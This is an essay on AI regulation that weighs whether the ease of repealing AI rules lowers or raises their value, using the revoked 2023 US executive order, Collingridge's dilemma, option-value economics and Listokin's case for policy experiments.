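# Reversibility as a Virtue of AI Regulation Under Deep Uncertainty

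## What it means for an AI rule to be reversible

Governments have been writing rules for artificial intelligence (AI) in earnest since about 2023. The United States issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, the European Union's AI Act followed in August 2024, and California and New York have since passed laws requiring developers of the most capable systems to publish their policies on catastrophic risk. A later government can undo any of these measures, just as it can undo laws on other subjects. President Trump, for example, revoked the executive order in January 2025.

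Whether reversibility is a defect or a merit matters most to people deciding where to put their effort. Governance work, meaning research, advocacy and public service aimed at laws, standards and institutions for AI, competes for talent and money with technical research on making AI systems safe. If a law can be undone after an election while a technical result lasts, that counts against governance work. But nobody understands AI very well yet, so rules about it will often be wrong, and the power to withdraw them then looks more like a safeguard. Both arguments are reasonable, and they seem to conflict partly because "reversible" can mean several things.

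### Three meanings of "reversible"

A rule is *legally* reversible if some body has the power to repeal or change it. For example, a president can modify or revoke the 2023 executive order like any other executive order (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025, *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*). Legal reversibility is easy to establish, and nearly every rule has it to some degree.

*Political* reversibility is the likelihood that a body with the power to change a rule will change it. The European Union can amend the AI Act by passing another law, so the Act is legally reversible, but Kolt and colleagues expected in 2025 that it would be difficult to amend. Such political forecasts can go wrong when a government or an economy changes. Entrenchment is anything that makes a rule harder to change than it was to adopt. It can be legal, such as a requirement for a two-thirds vote, or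 political, such as a group of companies that have already paid to comply and want their competitors to pay too.

Repealing a rule may not undo its effects. If a rule requires developers to report to the government on their most powerful models, as the 2023 order did, repeal ends future reports, but officials keep what they learned from earlier ones, and a company may keep the testing team it hired to comply. Other lasting effects are less welcome. If a government allows a company to publish a powerful model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system, which anyone can then copy and run), it can withdraw its permission a year later but can't withdraw the copies people have already made.

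A rule can have some of these properties without the others. An order that lasts fifteen months can leave habits that last for decades, and a statute that is never repealed can lose most of its effect because the regulator stops enforcing it. The worry that governance gains will vanish therefore holds only if a government can repeal the rule and is willing to, and if the rule's effects end with the repeal. For most purposes, the useful definition combines the legal and political meanings and treats a rule as reversible (or revocable) if a government can withdraw or change it easily enough that this might actually happen, whether or not some of the rule's effects persist.

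### Which legal forms are hardest to undo

A rule's legal form determines how much procedure is needed to repeal it. In the United States, the forms rank roughly as follows, from easiest to hardest to repeal.

| Form | Who can undo it | What that takes |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | The company that made it | A decision by its management, and some loss of reputation |
| Agency guidance | The agency that issued it | A new version or a notice of withdrawal |
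| Executive order | The sitting president | A signature |
| Agency rule | The agency | As a rule, public notice, a period for comments, stated reasons, and a defence in court if someone sues |
| Statute | The legislature | A majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or two-thirds of both houses without it |
| Treaty | The states that joined it | Agreement of the parties to change the text, or notice to leave |
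| Constitution | Congress and the states | In the usual procedure, two-thirds of both houses and then three-quarters of the states |

The frameworks that Kolt and colleagues compare fit this order fairly well. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards, released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. This framework is at the soft end because it is not binding, and NIST calls it a "living document" and numbered the first edition 1.0, like software. The executive order ranks a little higher because it imposed binding reporting duties, and the EU AI Act ranks higher still.

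The order is only approximate. Guidance and executive orders rank close together, because NIST plans to take formal public input when it revises its framework, whereas a president can revoke an order without consulting anyone. The treaty's place is the least certain, because rewriting a treaty is usually harder than rewriting a statute, but leaving one may be easier. President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 on six months' notice and without a vote in Congress.

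A single law can also contain several forms. The main text of the EU AI Act is a statute, but Kolt and colleagues list easier ways to change the rules that are built into it: the European Commission can change certain provisions through delegated and implementing acts, and much of the detail sits in technical standards and a code of practice. Some parts of the Act are therefore easier to reverse than others. The table ranks only legal reversibility, and political support also matters, so a popular executive order may well outlast an unpopular statute.

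### Deep uncertainty and ordinary risk

The expectation that AI rules will often be wrong is based on a kind of ignorance that the economist Frank Knight called "uncertainty." In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he used the word for situations so unusual that there is no group of similar instances to count. He reserved "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed across such a group, either by calculation or from past statistics. An insurer can't say which houses will burn down this year, but it can price a policy because it has records of many thousands of houses.

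He also conceded that a person who faces a single case will form an estimate anyway, and will treat it much like any other probability. So the distinction is compatible with guessing at the odds of an AI catastrophe. Guessing becomes a problem when many people must decide together, their guesses differ by a large factor, and no existing record can settle the disagreement.

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) built this disagreement into their definition of deep uncertainty. They define it as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how the main forces at work relate to one another, what probabilities to assign to the important variables, or how to value the possible outcomes. A policy tuned to the best available forecast may then fail badly if the forecast is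 wrong. Lempert and colleagues recommend looking for robust strategies, which do reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, as judged by people with different values. They add that such strategies often change as new information comes in.

There are degrees of uncertainty between the insurer's and this one. Marchau and colleagues (2019), in the introduction to their textbook, set out four levels. Rubbish collection is at the first level, because the past predicts it well enough. Choosing a supermarket queue is at the second, where one can work with probabilities. At the third, one can list a few plausible futures but can't assign probabilities to them, and a sensible response is to keep an umbrella in the car. The fourth level is deep uncertainty, where there are very many plausible futures or people know only that they do not know. Gathering more information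 in advance can't reduce this uncertainty enough to settle the decision, so Marchau and colleagues would replace "predict-then-act" with "monitor and adapt".

Some aspects of AI don't belong at the fourth level. The computation used to train models grew by a factor of four to five a year between 2010 and 2024, according to Kolt and colleagues, and a model's average error in predicting text falls along a fairly regular curve as developers increase computation, data and model size. Some AI rules also don't depend on a forecast, since a legislator who wants to ban fake intimate images of real people, for example, already knows the harm.

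The regular curve doesn't show which particular things the next model will be able to do. Kolt and colleagues give the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the mathematician Terence Tao expected to remain too difficult for AI for at least several years. Earlier models had solved 2% of them, but OpenAI's o3 then solved more than 25%. This is one anecdote, but the error is instructive because Tao is about as well qualified as anyone to judge a mathematics problem.

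The pace of progress is uncertain too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, treats very different paths to 2030 as plausible. As the law firm Wiggin quotes it, progress could slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or "accelerate dramatically" if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. The evidence on emerging risks is also uneven, and for some, particularly those that depend on future capabilities, it consists of modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theory. Kolt and colleagues argue that neither technologists nor policymakers can reliably predict what AI systems will be able to do or what harm they will cause to others.

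The remaining part of the RAND definition concerns how to value outcomes. In their AI governance essay *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) say there is currently no scientifically certain way to determine whether the potential benefits of transformative AI (AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did) outweigh the potential risks. So all three parts of the definition apply, at least to rules aimed at the most advanced systems.

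### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why it is hard to wait until the uncertainty clears. While a technology is young, people can still change it, but they do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow", as the book is quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018).

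Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. Seventy years later everyone could see the problems, but changing anything had become very difficult. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, presents the argument as a logical dilemma. Either we try to control a technology by predicting its consequences, and fail because the predictions are unreliable, or we react to the consequences, and fail because the technology has become rigid. It becomes rigid because other technologies come to depend on it, so changing it means changing many others.

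The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* helps to show that a technology's effects become evident only as companies deploy it, scale it up and embed it in economic and social life, and that this same process makes the technology hard to change. Better foresight alone is therefore unlikely to remove the problem.

Collingridge, who followed the philosopher Karl Popper in thinking that people are bound to err, gave up on early prediction and looked for decisions that are easy to correct. In his definition, quoted by Croy, a decision is "highly corrigible" when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and they can eliminate that damage quickly and cheaply. Genus and Stirling fill in the practical advice. They recommend keeping several options open to avoid depending on any one technology, and preferring many small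 units to a few very large ones with long lead times and specialised infrastructure. Where the cost of applying a remedy is unknown, they recommend the option with low fixed costs, so that less money is lost if it turns out to be a mistake.

Collingridge had in mind technologies such as nuclear power, high-rise housing and the space shuttle, but his test also applies to rules about technology, because they too are decisions under ignorance. Applying it to a rule that requires a licence to train any model above a certain amount of computation means estimating how soon anyone would notice that the threshold was wrong, how much harm the error would do until then, and how long it would take to change the threshold. The repeal procedure affects only the last of these. An executive order that a president can revoke quickly still does poorly on the test if nobody is measuring its effects.

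A rule may be easy to correct while the technology it governs is not. If a light rule lets companies build AI into hospitals and power grids, a legislature can tighten the rule later with a short bill, but by then removing the systems may be very expensive. A strict rule might keep the technology small and easy to change while creating an agency and a compliance industry that resist any loosening. Collingridge's remedy doesn't settle whether to keep the rule or the technology flexible when one can't do both.

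Croy's main objection is that flexibility costs money, and that early on nobody can tell how much to spend on it. If people in 1908 couldn't foresee air pollution, they couldn't have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. The mistakes might be trivial or rare, and when a problem is urgent, a less flexible course can be more reasonable. Croy concludes that the case for corrigibility requires some ability to predict, and he would settle for including some corrigible options among those that people pursue. This seems right about technologies but has somewhat less force for rules, because the law fixes the procedure for repeal in advance, whatever the rule is about, so that part of the cost is known. The damage that a mistaken AI rule would do is still as hard to estimate as Croy says.

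Genus and Stirling also point out that Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say in correcting it, but didn't explain how to decide who those people are or how they could exert influence against more powerful interests. Rules face the same difficulty, called regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry or another narrow interest instead of the public. Capture can shape both the original rule and its revision.

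Economists use the term "option value" for the extra worth of a choice that leaves other choices open until more is known, and in simple cases they can calculate it. Gibson and Tang (2025), in *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, apply the idea to AI rules, treating regulation as an investment with options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it. They add the condition that governments must keep monitoring how the regulation works and be willing to reopen the decision when new information arrives.

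## The case that reversible gains are worth less

Whoever is in office can abandon a rule, and after an election that may be someone who never wanted it. This gives people who prefer technical work to governance work a serious objection. If a researcher proves that a training method is safe under certain conditions, or writes a tool that detects hidden behaviour in a model, the proof and the tool stay available whoever wins the next election. A rule's supporters, however, have to win the argument for it again after every change of government. If a year's work could produce either a technique or a rule, and both would reduce the danger equally at first, the technique should therefore reduce it for longer.

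A small annual chance of repeal becomes a large one over a decade, so the objection can apply even if repeal is unlikely in any single year. A rule's supporters may also have to keep paying people to lobby legislators and answer lawsuits long after a government adopts it, whereas a published proof needs very little upkeep.

### Executive Order 14110 and the reporting rule

The main example is US Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023. Its most demanding part concerned "dual-use foundation models", which are very large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health (Federal Register, 2023). President Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from any company that was developing such a model or showed an intent to. The companies had to report how they were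 training the model and protecting the training from sophisticated attackers, which people or companies held the weights and how securely, and how the model had performed in red-teaming, where testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. Until NIST had written guidance on red-teaming, the reports had to include any results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and the possibility that a model could copy itself.

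At first the duty applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, or more than 10²³ if they were trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. The Commerce Department was to update these thresholds regularly, so officials could have corrected a badly chosen number without a new order.

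Much of the rest was instructions to agencies. NIST was to write guidelines for safe development and red-teaming, and the Department of Energy was to build tools to test whether a model could help with nuclear, chemical or biological threats. Commerce was to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that might be useful for cyberattacks. The reporting duty gave the government information but no power to block a release.

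Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security began with a mandatory survey, which it sent on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. It did not propose a lasting requirement until September 2024, when it published *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) in the Federal Register. Under the proposed rule, a company would notify the Bureau every quarter of any relevant activity in that quarter or planned for the following six months. The Bureau would then send more detailed questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have to keep reporting until it had filed seven quarterly reports with nothing new in them.

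Winter and Bullock put the total burden at about five companies each sending one email every few months. That leaves out follow-up questions, but even with them the burden looks small for companies of this size. They report that none of the AI companies that would have been subject to the rule objected to the basic idea during the comment period, although OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes to what they would report and how often. Some conservatives objected to the rule's legal basis, the Defense Production Act, which lets the president secure industrial supplies for national defence. After reading the public comments, the Institute for Law & AI thought a court challenge unlikely and called the reporting requirements "here to stay", unless the next administration scrapped the rule.

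President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, which removed the instruction on which the proposed reporting rule was based. The rule was still on a list of the Bureau's planned rules that Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reproduced that September. By April 2026, Winter and Bullock were describing it as abandoned. The rule never went beyond a proposal, so no company had to file a quarterly report, although Winter and Bullock write as though the government had been collecting information under it. The collection that the Bureau described when it published the proposal was the survey.

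The order was in force for just under fifteen months, and the Bureau took more than ten of them to publish a proposal. After comments closed on 11 October 2024, it had about a hundred days to finish. A faster agency might not have saved the rule, even though a new administration can't repeal a finished regulation with a signature. In January 2025 the outgoing administration issued a completed rule on exports of advanced AI chips, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. In May, before companies had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it was dropping the rule. The announcement was enough to end the rule in practice, although the formal repeal was still on the agency's agenda in September.

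According to the same agenda, however, the Bureau planned to finalise another chip rule from January 2025, which included new reporting requirements for certain higher-risk customers. The new administration apparently had no general objection to making companies report, at least on exports.

### What survived

Officials kept what they had learned from the survey, and some cooperation on testing continued. The Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress, describes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) agreements that gave NIST access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. These agreements did not cover all the leading companies or provide for publishing the results. In 2026, Winter and Bullock still described the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, as evaluating models before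 release jointly with its British counterpart.

They also thought it unlikely that the Trump administration would replace the lost reporting requirements. On 2 June 2026, six weeks after their essay appeared, the president signed Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service notes that some of its tasks resemble those of the 2023 order. Agencies are to develop classified tests of advanced models' abilities in cyber operations, and companies may give the government 30 days to examine a new model before other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, receive it. Companies take part voluntarily. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that an earlier outline allowed 90 days, and that the final text prohibits any requirement for a licence or advance clearance.

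Part of the original purpose came back after about sixteen months, but without the legal duty, which is a substantial loss. The Institute for Law & AI had pointed out that a company under a voluntary commitment decides what to share and when, while the proposed rule would have let the Bureau choose what to ask and would have carried civil and criminal penalties. The Congressional Research Service also warns of gaps in the new arrangement if major developers decline to take part.

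The transparency laws in California and New York partly replace the former federal reporting duty, but published safety policies reveal much less than confidential test results. A federal duty could still return in some form. In December 2025 Trump told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding to consider, but not necessarily adopt, a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws, according to the Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents (2025).

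What lasted was mostly what companies were willing to do anyway. Governance work had added the compulsory part, so losing that part is stronger evidence for the objection than the repeal alone. But this is one case, and an executive order is about the easiest binding rule to undo.

### The arithmetic of repeal

Suppose a rule has a 25% chance of repeal each year, whatever its age. It lasts four years on average (1 divided by 0.25), and its chance of surviving five years is 0.75⁵, or about 24%. If the danger arrives at the end of the fifth year, the rule gives on average about 24% of the protection a permanent rule would give. The rule would have to be about 4.2 times as protective while in force to be worth as much on that date as a permanent technical result.

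The result depends heavily on the assumed rate:

| Chance of repeal each year | Average life | Survives 2 years | Survives 5 years | Survives 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years | 90% | 77% | 60% |
| 10% | 10 years | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| 25% | 4 years | 56% | 24% | 6% |
| 50% | 2 years | 25% | 3% | 0.1% |

The 25% figure is an assumption, and a pessimistic one for most laws, since it implies a 68% chance of repeal within each four-year presidential term. It may be about right, or even too low, for an executive order that the other party dislikes.

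A constant rate is also unrealistic. The 2023 order was nearly safe while Biden was president, and then Trump revoked it on his first day in office. For rules of this kind, counting changes of government makes more sense than counting years. A president who signs an order in the first month of a term can expect it to last almost four years, while one who signs it a year before an election may get fifteen months.

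The calculation also treats repeal as final, although governments sometimes bring a rule back. If a repealed rule had a 25% chance of revival each year, the chance that it would be in force at the end of year five would rise from 24% to about 52%. A revival chance of zero is too low, but the June 2026 order suggests that 25% is too high, because a revived rule may be much weaker than the original.

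### Replies to the objection

The discount applies to bad rules as well. A rule might do ten units of good in year five if its authors are right about AI, and ten units of harm if they are wrong. If the rule has a 24% chance of surviving until then, the expected good falls to 2.4 units, and so does the expected harm. The objection includes only the reduction in good, so it depends on the assumption that the rule is good.

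How much this matters depends on how confident one is. If the authors have a 60% chance of being right, a permanent version of the rule is worth two units in expectation (six minus four) and the revocable version about half a unit. If they have only a 40% chance, the permanent version is worth minus two and the revocable one about minus a half. As long as good and bad rules are equally likely to survive, reversibility pulls the value towards zero from either side and can't turn a good bet into a bad one. (If governments repeal bad rules more readily than good ones, reversibility could even raise the value, but that depends on who does the repealing.)

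This reply is less persuasive to people who are already confident in a particular rule. Some advocates argued in 2025 that requiring a company to consult an auditor, an insurer or a regulator before releasing a billion-dollar model is clearly beneficial. Anyone who agrees should accept that the rule's benefits are worth less because they may not last, and ask whether the rule is still worth the effort. A funder choosing among many proposals, some of them probably mistaken, has more reason to care that mistaken rules will also fade.

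A rule also doesn't need to last if it is in force during the years that matter. At the same 25% rate, a rule has a 56% chance of still being in force when a danger arrives at the end of year two. A reporting duty might do most of its good in a single quarter, if a company discovers during that quarter that its model can help people make biological weapons and has to tell the government. But nobody knows in advance which years will matter. And if the danger falls within one presidential term, the average life of rules matters much less than whether the current president wants this one.

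Technical results protect nobody until developers adopt them, and they can go out of date as systems change. If a safety technique has a 50% chance of adoption, the rule in the earlier comparison needs to be 2.1 times as protective instead of 4.2 times. Some advocates of governance work concede that good technical ideas spread on their own because developers want reliable systems. That is plausible for a cheap technique that also improves the product, but less so for one that delays a release, and the same advocates say that competition pushes companies to cut testing short. A company can drop an expensive precaution without voters' approval, and sometimes a rule keeps such a precaution in use.

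### The 2025 debate over strategy

In January 2025, as the new administration took office, people working on AI safety began to argue about whether their plans still made sense. Some held that recent events had made many governance strategies obsolete, and probably some technical ones too. Their reasons included the change of government, shorter forecasts of the time left before AI matches human abilities, and the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had come close to the American leaders with far less computation.

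On governance, they mainly complained that many people had planned for another Democratic administration. They now expected less from international agreements that ignored Trump's interests, from cooperation with Britain and the European Union, and from a national version of SB 1047, a vetoed 2024 California bill on the most expensive AI models. A change of government can reduce the value of contacts, draft bills and expertise even when there is no rule to repeal, and the arithmetic above doesn't include that loss.

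They recommended speaking to the general public and to conservative elites, writing proposals that would appeal to the new administration, and taking jobs inside AI companies. They did not conclude that people should abandon politics for technical research. Their advice to discount any plan that would take several years to produce results counts against slow technical research as much as against slow legislation.

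A few months later, one advocate argued for moving people and money from governance research to advocacy. The advocate estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and thought there should be more advocates than researchers. In the advocate's view, companies have commercial reasons to release risky models, and the problem is already well understood. Changing those incentives requires more political support, since even an excellent policy has no effect until a politician champions it.

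This argument starts from nearly the same premise as the durability objection, that technical ideas spread by themselves while rules need constant support, but reaches the opposite conclusion. If rules fail for lack of support, more support should make them last longer. Cutting the annual chance of repeal from 25% to 10% raises five-year survival from 24% to 59%, which increases expected protection in year five as much as making the rule two and a half times as effective. The argument's weak point is that nobody in the debate had measured whether advocates can achieve such a reduction, or how much support that would take.

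Regulation may also come too late. The advocates' own optimistic estimate was that a bill with massive support in May 2025 might lead to working regulations by October 2027, and that companies might not change their behaviour until about 2030 if a popular movement had to be built first. For someone who expects the danger in 2028, a rule that takes effect in 2030 is worthless however long it lasts. The advocates answered that this is a reason to start at once, and that even a law that later becomes obsolete protects people in the meantime.

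The participants also disagreed about the 2023 order. Some thought safety advocates had worked too closely with the Biden administration, and so created lasting Republican opposition to an issue that had been fairly neutral. Others thought the opposition was shallow, a mixture of general dislike of regulation and a wish to reject whatever Biden had done. Critics of the order added that it would have reduced catastrophic risk only slightly, because a company could report an alarming test result and release the model anyway. Its defenders replied that having to report a bad result gives a company a strong reason to fix the problem, and that the order had made safety testing more prominent inside the companies.

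Later events partly support the view that the opposition was shallow. The president who revoked the 2023 order asked companies for early access to their models in 2026, and the Congressional Research Service says his administration also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The administration was evidently willing to use compulsion in a case that worried it. But as of July 2026 it had not restored a standing requirement for all frontier developers to report their test results.

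## The case that a revocable rule is worth more

The arithmetic of repeal assumed that a government is equally likely to repeal good rules and bad ones. If repeal is selective, meaning that the government repeals bad rules more often than good ones, a revocable rule may be worth more than the same rule made permanent. Economists studying forests and wilderness land developed this reasoning in the 1970s, and a legal scholar extended it to laws in 2008.

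### Option value

Suppose a government must decide whether to build on a forest. Building is worth 10 for certain. Keeping the forest is worth 20 if people turn out to value it highly, which has a 40% chance of happening, and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is 8. A planner who compares 10 with 8 will build.

Now suppose the government will find out in a year how much people value the forest. By waiting, it can keep the forest if it turns out to be worth 20 and build otherwise. On average that gives 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 10 = 14, which is 4 more than building at once, before subtracting any loss from the delay. The planner went wrong by treating both choices as final, when only clearing the old forest can't be undone.

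Economists call the extra 4 *quasi-option value*. Arrow and Fisher (1974) introduced the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It doesn't depend on any dislike of risk, since the government in the example cares only about the average result.

In the same year, Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, discussed a plan for a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. His main result is that planners who replace each uncertain quantity with its average will make irreversible choices too often. If D is the value of developing the land and P the uncertain value of preserving it, the planner who can't learn gets the larger of D and the average of P. The planner who waits and learns gets the average of whichever is larger, and that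 can never be less:

E[max(D, P)] ≥ max(D, E[P])

In the forest example the left side is 14 and the right side is 10.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in their book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A company that builds a factory today gives up the chance to see next year's prices first, so the factory should earn enough to cover its cost and the value of that lost chance. According to Li's summary of their theory in *Metis AI* (2026), a paper on which computer tasks resist automation, making an irreversible commitment is equivalent to exercising a financial option when the outcome is uncertain and the timing is flexible. Economists call such choices "real options". In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) examined how this theory relates to the one he had developed with Arrow. The two theories'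 measures of option value can differ in size, but both require uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

A choice has option value when a government can still reverse it, whether that means adopting an AI rule or waiting. Adopting a rule that is easy to repeal keeps open the choice of doing without it. But when a rule would be hard to repeal, waiting has the option value, and some people use this as an argument for delay.

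How a government learns also matters. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", in which information arrives with time whether or not anyone builds. That assumption is often false for rules. A government that waits a year will know more about AI, but unless another country or state has tried a licensing rule, it will know little more about how licensing works. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, found that the case for delaying the technology also depends on how regulators learn. If they learn about harms from real-world use, faster adoption is generally favoured. His result is about AI systems, but a similar argument favours trying out rules whose effects regulators can learn only by seeing them in use.

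### Listokin's argument for trying uncertain policies

Yair Listokin, a law professor at Yale, argues in *Learning Through Policy Variation* (2008) that wide variation in a policy's possible results is an advantage when a government can change the policy after seeing how it works. The government can drop a failure after one period and keep a success indefinitely. He thinks two familiar approaches often lead to bad choices in this situation. Cost-benefit analysts choose the policy with the best predicted average result and ignore how widely the results might vary. Followers of the conservative thinker Edmund Burke distrust such predictions and prefer small steps from established practice.

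His main example compares two policies. Policy A costs nothing to introduce and brings $50 of benefit a year for certain. Policy B costs $20 to introduce and has a 20% chance of bringing $120 a year and an 80% chance of bringing nothing, so its average benefit is only $24. Policy A looks better in every respect. But suppose that a one-year trial reveals whether B works, that the government can go back to A at no cost, and that it discounts future benefits by 10% a year. Then A alone is worth $500 over all future years, while trying B first is worth $585.82. If B fails, the government loses the introduction cost and one year of A. If it succeeds, the government gains an extra $70 every year from then on. (Listokin leaves B's first-year benefit undiscounted. Discounting it gives about $584.)

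With the same payoffs, B is worth trying even if its chance of success is only about 10%. The threshold is roughly 9%, and Listokin calculates that at 8% B falls just short, at about $495. Under deep uncertainty, people who put the chance at 20% and at 60% can therefore agree on the trial, but people who put it at 5% and at 20% can't, and they may have no record that would settle the disagreement. Listokin answers that one can assume the worst about a reversible policy and still favour trying it, but this works only if the assumed worst still leaves enough chance of a large success.

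Time is a more serious obstacle for AI rules. If the government has to keep B for four years before it can tell whether B works, trying B first is worth slightly less than $500, and A is the better choice. If the trial takes only three years, trying B first is worth about $520 and is still the better choice. Officials might learn within a few quarters whether a reporting duty gives them anything useful. But a rule meant to prevent rare disasters could be in force for a decade without anyone being able to tell whether it has prevented one.

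Listokin also assumes that a successful policy stays successful forever. AI changes quickly, so a rule that works well this year may do little in three years. If B's extra benefit were temporary and the government went back to A when it ended, the benefit would have to last about six years to make the trial worthwhile. The argument is therefore stronger for rules that aren't tied to a particular generation of models, such as a duty to report serious accidents, than for a fixed computation threshold.

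Listokin notes that trying B is also more attractive if the result helps predict whether similar policies would work. If companies had filed quarterly reports under the rule proposed in 2024, officials might have learned whether they could understand such reports and act on them, and that would have helped them judge a more ambitious licensing scheme.

Listokin reverses his advice for policies that governments can't undo. In another of his examples, B has a 60% chance of success, so its average result is better than A's, but it is permanent once adopted, like the building in the forest example. If the government will learn B's true value within a year anyway, adopting B now is worth $700, while waiting for that information before choosing is worth about $874.

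Most policies fall between these extremes. When Listokin assumes that any policy must stay in place for four years, he finds that the government should choose the one with the better average. So a government has reason to gamble on a rule it can withdraw quickly, to choose the rule with the better average if withdrawal is slow, and often to wait if it could never withdraw the rule.

He expects agency rules to be better suited to experiments than statutes are, and statutes to be better suited than constitutional amendments. Notice and comment is burdensome, he writes, but not prohibitively so, and a new administration can change regulatory policy far faster than it can change a statute. This largely matches the earlier ranking of legal forms, and it suggests putting the most speculative details of AI regulation into agency rules. The 2023 order did roughly this when it required the Commerce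 Department to keep its computation thresholds up to date.

Experiments are more valuable when several governments can learn from them. Listokin calculates that with two states, a policy with only an 8% chance of success becomes worth trying. One state bears the risk, the other copies the policy if it works, and the average value is about $525 per state instead of $500. He opposes most preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, because it removes the variation that states could learn from. But each state would prefer another to go first, so he expects too few experiments and proposes federal grants to encourage them. State AI laws can be harder to learn from, because if a developer responds to California's law by changing its practices everywhere, the other states no longer show what would have happened without it.

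In *Randomizing Law*, Abramowicz, Ayres and Listokin (2011) later proposed deliberate experiments as a way to learn more. They argue that theory can't settle many policy disputes because different theories point in different directions, and that many national questions offer little variation to study. In his earlier article, Listokin mentions that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had already assigned companies at random to different rules on short selling. Random assignment would be hard to use for the most advanced AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds in its proposed reporting rule, which is too few for a random comparison to show much. A rule for the thousands of businesses that use AI might be easier to test.

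The theory so far assumes a policymaker who wants what is best for the public. Without that assumption, Listokin finds, his argument could give politicians "cover" to do a favour for a special interest and call it a bold experiment. He adds that easy repeal makes such favours less valuable, since a bad policy may not last long. Livermore, in *The Perils of Experimentation*, distinguishes information that helps people deliberate about a policy from political information, and he warns that policy learning has "mischievous" uses as well as beneficial ones. A government that can repeal rules might not choose well which ones to repeal. Listokin's numerical examples don't account for this, because his policymaker always drops the failures and keeps the successes.

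### A worked example with imperfect review

The following example allows for mistakes in repeal. Its numbers are an illustration and don't come from data on AI laws. A rule is good with probability p, in which case it brings a benefit of b each year, or it is bad, in which case it does harm of c each year. If nobody repeals it, it runs for T years. An entrenched rule is therefore worth

T × [pb − (1 − p)c]

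The revocable version is the same rule with one review after t years. At the review, the government repeals a bad rule with probability q and a good one with probability w. Until then the two versions do exactly the same amount of good or harm. For the remaining T − t years, repeal saves an average of (1 − p)qc a year by removing bad rules and loses an average of pwb a year by removing good ones. Revocability therefore adds

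(T − t) × [(1 − p)qc − pwb]

Suppose the rule would run for ten years, with a review after two. It has a 60% chance of being good, and b and c are both 10. The entrenched rule is worth 10 × (6 − 4) = 20. If reviewers repeal 70% of bad rules and 20% of good ones, revocability adds 8 × (2.8 − 1.2) = 12.8, so the revocable rule is worth 32.8. If they repeal half of each, revocability changes the value by 8 × (2 − 3) = −8, so the revocable rule is worth 12.

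| How the review works | Repeals bad rules (q) | Repeals good rules (w) | Value of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review (entrenched) | 0% | 0% | 20 |
| Never makes a mistake | 100% | 0% | 52 |
| Fairly selective | 70% | 20% | 32.8 |
| Just selective enough | 60% | 40% | 20 |
| Random | 50% | 50% | 12 |
| Mostly repeals good rules | 20% | 70% | −7.2 |

So revocability helps only if repeal is selective enough. Random repeal reduces the value of a rule that is good on balance, and so does repeal that is only slightly better than random. The formula is positive when q/w is greater than pb/[(1 − p)c], which is 1.5 here, so reviewers must be more than one and a half times as likely to repeal a bad rule as a good one. The threshold is above 1 because the rule's expected benefit is greater than its expected harm. The last row could describe regulatory capture at the review.

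The effect is larger for a rule that is probably a mistake. If the chance that the rule is good is only 40%, the entrenched version is worth −20, and a government would do better with no rule. The revocable version is worth 7.2 with the fairly selective review. With these payoffs, an entrenched rule is worth adopting only if it has a better than even chance of being good, while a revocable one needs only about a 34% chance. This is Listokin's conclusion, adjusted to allow for mistakes at the review. It is the strongest reason to count revocability as a merit in AI rules, because people who aren't sure that a rule is right can still support trying it if it can be revoked.

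### What the answer depends on

Two people can accept the formula and still disagree about an AI rule, because they put different numbers into it.

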